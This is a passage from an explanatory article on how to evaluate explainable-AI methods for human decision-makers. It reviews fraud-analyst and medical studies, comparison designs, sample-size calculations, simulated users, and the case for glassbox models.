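Seeing the model's score lowered the analysts' accuracy by 11 points in the 2021 study and raised it by almost 6 in the follow-up. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the 2021 study found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. So neither study found clear evidence that explanations made the analysts more accurate than the score alone did.

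In the follow-up, TreeSHAP significantly slowed the analysts down, by 16 seconds per order, as did TreeInterpreter, by 14 seconds. The analysts said they were sure of their decisions 27% to 36% of the time with explanations, depending on the method, compared with 24% with the score alone. However, they did not escalate significantly fewer orders.

### Which design changes mattered

The researchers changed several things at once, so the two studies can't show exactly how much each change mattered. If only 15% of the orders in 2021 had been fraudulent, and the analysts had still caught the same share of frauds and declined the same share of honest orders, accuracy would have been 77% with the data alone, 72% with the score and 78–81% with explanations. Changing only the fraud rate is therefore enough to change whether analysts are more accurate with the data alone or with explanations. The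 fraud rate doesn't account for the apparent gain from explanations over the score, which would still be 6 to 8 points. That gain may have been due to chance, since the margin of error was about 9 points.

The choice of measure also matters. At a fraud rate of 15%, someone who approved every order would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. In the follow-up, the analysts were most accurate with LIME but also lost the most revenue. They declined fewer honest orders than with the score alone, but missed 61% of the frauds instead of 51%. The differences in lost revenue were not statistically significant, even when Amarasinghe and colleagues tried other plausible weights.

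The fake explanations led to about the same accuracy and losses as the real ones. The analysts rated the quality of the information much lower when the explanations were fake, but this had little effect on their decisions.

The follow-up has limits too. Its margin of error for accuracy was about 5 points, so it could have missed a modest benefit or harm. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds. The conditions also came in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP first among the explanations and the fake ones last, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations before they reached the fake ones. Some analysts seem to have checked the explanations against the data more carefully than they would in live work, which may have slowed them down.

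### Newer tests with professionals

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values in 3,735 case reviews. The 37 participants included professional fraud analysts, and each reviewed cases with and without explanations. No version improved their performance, but explanations consistently made them more confident. These findings support the earlier results, although some of the same researchers ran all three studies and not every participant was a professional.

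Medical studies are somewhat more favourable to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images with an AI's advice, then the same images with both advice and explanations. Their accuracy, averaged over melanomas and harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. The gain was statistically significant, but the explanations always came second, so part of it may be due to seeing the same images again. A comparison group that saw the images twice without explanations would have shown how large that part was.

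The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Advice raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

### Choosing the decision, users and cases

A team should begin by writing down which decision the explanation is supposed to improve and how it will measure the improvement. The goal should be specific enough to test, such as "Reduce the revenue lost on reviewed orders without adding more than five seconds per order" rather than "Help analysts understand the model." An explanation that suits one purpose can be wrong for another, as with credit refusals.

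*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move money. The analysts found SHAP plots slow to interpret, and reported that summaries written by a language model helped them form a first hypothesis faster. This feedback is useful but isn't a controlled test. The team could time analysts on comparable alerts with plots, with summaries and with neither, and check whether the faster decisions were still right.

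A team should test explanations on the people who will use them. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people received advice from a language model while judging whether tutors had praised students well. Neither of the two styles of explanation significantly improved performance, and both took extra time. People without tutoring experience followed the advice more consistently and gained from it, while experienced tutors often overrode correct advice. A test on novices would therefore have been misleading about how tutors use the advice.

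Participants should also keep their usual tools during the test. *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) found that police analysts who look for crimes by the same offender often checked the AI's suggestions against their traditional analysis of offenders' behaviour. If participants can't make such checks in a test, an explanation may look more useful than it would be in practice.

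*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) recommends that a team first run a small pilot without explanations to find out what information people lack. If the analysts miss fraud because they don't notice mismatched addresses, an explanation that lists the price and the time of day won't help.

A team can then use automatic tests to rule out unsuitable methods, such as those whose output hardly changes when someone scrambles the model, but shouldn't use them to choose the best one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that standard scores for faithfulness and brevity did not predict how clear people found an explanation or how much it helped their decisions.

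The team should include cases where the model is wrong and report those results separately. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) did this with visual puzzles. After participants saw an explanation, their accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and went from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right. The study found no evidence that explanations helped more when the AI was wrong than when it was right, though the margin of error was wide.

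Wrong advice may be rare in real work. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, a test with 500 cases will contain only about 50 mistakes. Adding more mistakes makes the test more sensitive but, as with the 2021 study's fraud rate, may make people more suspicious than they would be at work. Reweighting the results corrects the average but not the change in behaviour. It is safer to measure the overall benefit on a realistic mix of cases and run a separate test with extra mistakes.

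### What each comparison isolates

Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier test in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in patients' oxygen levels. The doctors did better with a model and SHAP explanations than on their own, but nobody tested the model without SHAP, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. A full test needs five conditions:

| Condition | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
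|---|---|---|
| A. Case data only | – | – |
| B. Data and the model's output | A | Value of the advice |
| C. B plus a confidence score | B | Value of knowing how sure the model is |
| D. C plus an irrelevant explanation | C | Effect of having any explanation on the screen |
| E. C plus the real explanation | C and D | Value added to the confidence score, and value of the explanation's content |

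In fraud review, the risk score serves as both output and confidence score, so B and C are the same.

A team has to compare real explanations with both no explanations and irrelevant ones. In a reanalysis of an experiment on fake hotel reviews, *Explanations are a Means to an End* found that even heatmaps highlighting random words improved people's decisions. A team that compared real heatmaps only with no heatmaps could have credited the whole gain to the words they highlighted. Irrelevant explanations can also do harm, as *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports, so real explanations could beat irrelevant ones and still be no better than none.

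A team could also compare explanations with other ways of using the model. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed data from expert dermatologists and found that explanations did not improve on advice alone. Combining independent judgements from people and the AI raised accuracy by 3 points.

Each person should see the conditions in a random order and with different cases. The team should ask the same questions about confidence in every condition, which the 2021 study did not do.

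### How many people the test needs

Suppose a team randomly assigns people to two groups, one with explanations and one without. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power) with a test at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Here $d$ is the standardised effect, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting an effect of 0.5 requires about 63 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.09, Haag's average for adding explanations to advice, requires about 1,940 per group, or 3,880 in total, and few companies employ that many fraud analysts.

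Testing each person in both conditions reduces the number of people needed, because differences in skill between people largely cancel out. If $r$ is the correlation between a person's scores in the two conditions, the test needs about $15.7(1-r)/d^2$ people in total. With a correlation of 0.5, detecting an effect of $d = 0.5$ takes about 32 people, and detecting an effect of $d = 0.09$ takes about 970.

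A team with only three analysts can have each of them make many decisions. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the accuracies without and with explanations, the number of decisions needed in each condition is about

$$m = \frac{7.85\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a rise from 80% to 85% takes about 900 decisions per condition, or 300 per analyst, while detecting a rise to only 81% takes about 24,600 per condition. The formula assumes that decisions are independent, which is only roughly true when one person makes hundreds of them, so the analysis should allow for differences between analysts.

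A team may only need to know whether explanations help its own staff. The three analysts in the fraud studies were the retailer's entire team for this work, so a narrow claim about them was useful. Three analysts can't represent the whole profession, however many decisions they make.

The team should also decide in advance how large a benefit would make the explanations worth using. Jesus and colleagues chose 300 orders per explanation method to detect a 15-point difference in accuracy, so they could easily have missed a 5-point gain. If a smaller gain would matter but the team can't collect enough decisions to detect it, it should report the range of effects consistent with its results instead of concluding that explanations don't work.

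### Trying explanations on simulated users

Simulated users can help a small team decide which explanations to test on people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, train a separate machine-learning model to do the participant's task:

1. Collect questions with known answers, such as whether a model's output would rise if one feature rose.
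2. Give the simulated user the information a person would see, including the explanation, and train it to answer.
3. Measure its accuracy on new questions.
4. Repeat with other explanations and with none.

If the simulated user does no better with an explanation, the explanation probably adds little useful information for the task. The researchers compared simulated users with groups of 20 people on two tasks. One was the question in step 1, and the other was to detect the missing-values fault from Kaur and colleagues' experiment. The table shows the accuracy of each:

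| Explanation | Feature question: simulated | Feature question: people | Data fault: simulated | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulated users correctly identified the explanations that helped people most, and the best method depended on the task. But the simulated users were far more accurate than people, so their scores don't predict how much an explanation will help.

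Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, tried this on the follow-up fraud study. As with the real analysts, no explanation method clearly reduced the simulated users' losses. But the simulated users were no better than the model's risk score at predicting which orders the analysts would decline.

A simulated user of this kind doesn't get tired or trust an explanation because it looks thorough, so it can't show whether explanations will cause over-reliance. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) concludes for similar reasons that simulations can't yet replace people. *CoAX* (2026) tries to make simulated users more like real ones by modelling how people reason with feature attributions, using data from 335 participants. For now, simulation is best used to reject explanations that lack the necessary information before analysts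 spend time on them.

### Using a glassbox model instead

A team could also replace its model with a glassbox model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this is usually the better choice when mistakes are serious, and that it need not reduce accuracy. When data come in tables with meaningful features, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and the project team gained more by reading its models to find and correct problems in the data.

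Jesus and colleagues take the opposite view, that simpler models usually have much lower accuracy, but they don't test one on the fraud data. A team can settle this for its own task by training a simple model and a complex one, then comparing them on held-out cases using the measure that matters to the business. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people never try.

Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model itself. This is a good argument against methods such as LIME, which approximate the model with a simpler one. It applies less well to exact Shapley values, which correctly answer a narrow question about the model. She also objects that explanations leave out too much to be useful, which applies to both methods, as the AND and OR example showed. She adds that a team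 using a black box with an explanation has to troubleshoot both.

Some teams can't switch to an interpretable model. Jesus and colleagues did not have permission to change the retailer's model, and a company that buys predictions may never see how its supplier calculates them. Rudin acknowledges that suppliers can profit from this secrecy. She also accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images, though she thinks some forms of it are possible without losing accuracy.

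A glassbox model's display is guaranteed to be faithful, but people can still use it badly. Participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments were worse at correcting a model's large mistakes when they could see its calculation, and some of the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study misread a GAM. The GAM in Chen and colleagues' feature task didn't help people either, but they saw only importance scores for single cases. The GAM's full curves would have shown them the answer directly.

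To test a glassbox model, a team can give analysts one of three things: the black box's score, the glassbox model's score, or the glassbox model's score with its workings. Comparing the analysts' results in the first two conditions shows the effect of changing the model, and comparing the last two shows the effect of displaying its workings. If the workings don't help the analysts, the team can leave them off the review screen and still let its data scientists use them to look for faults.
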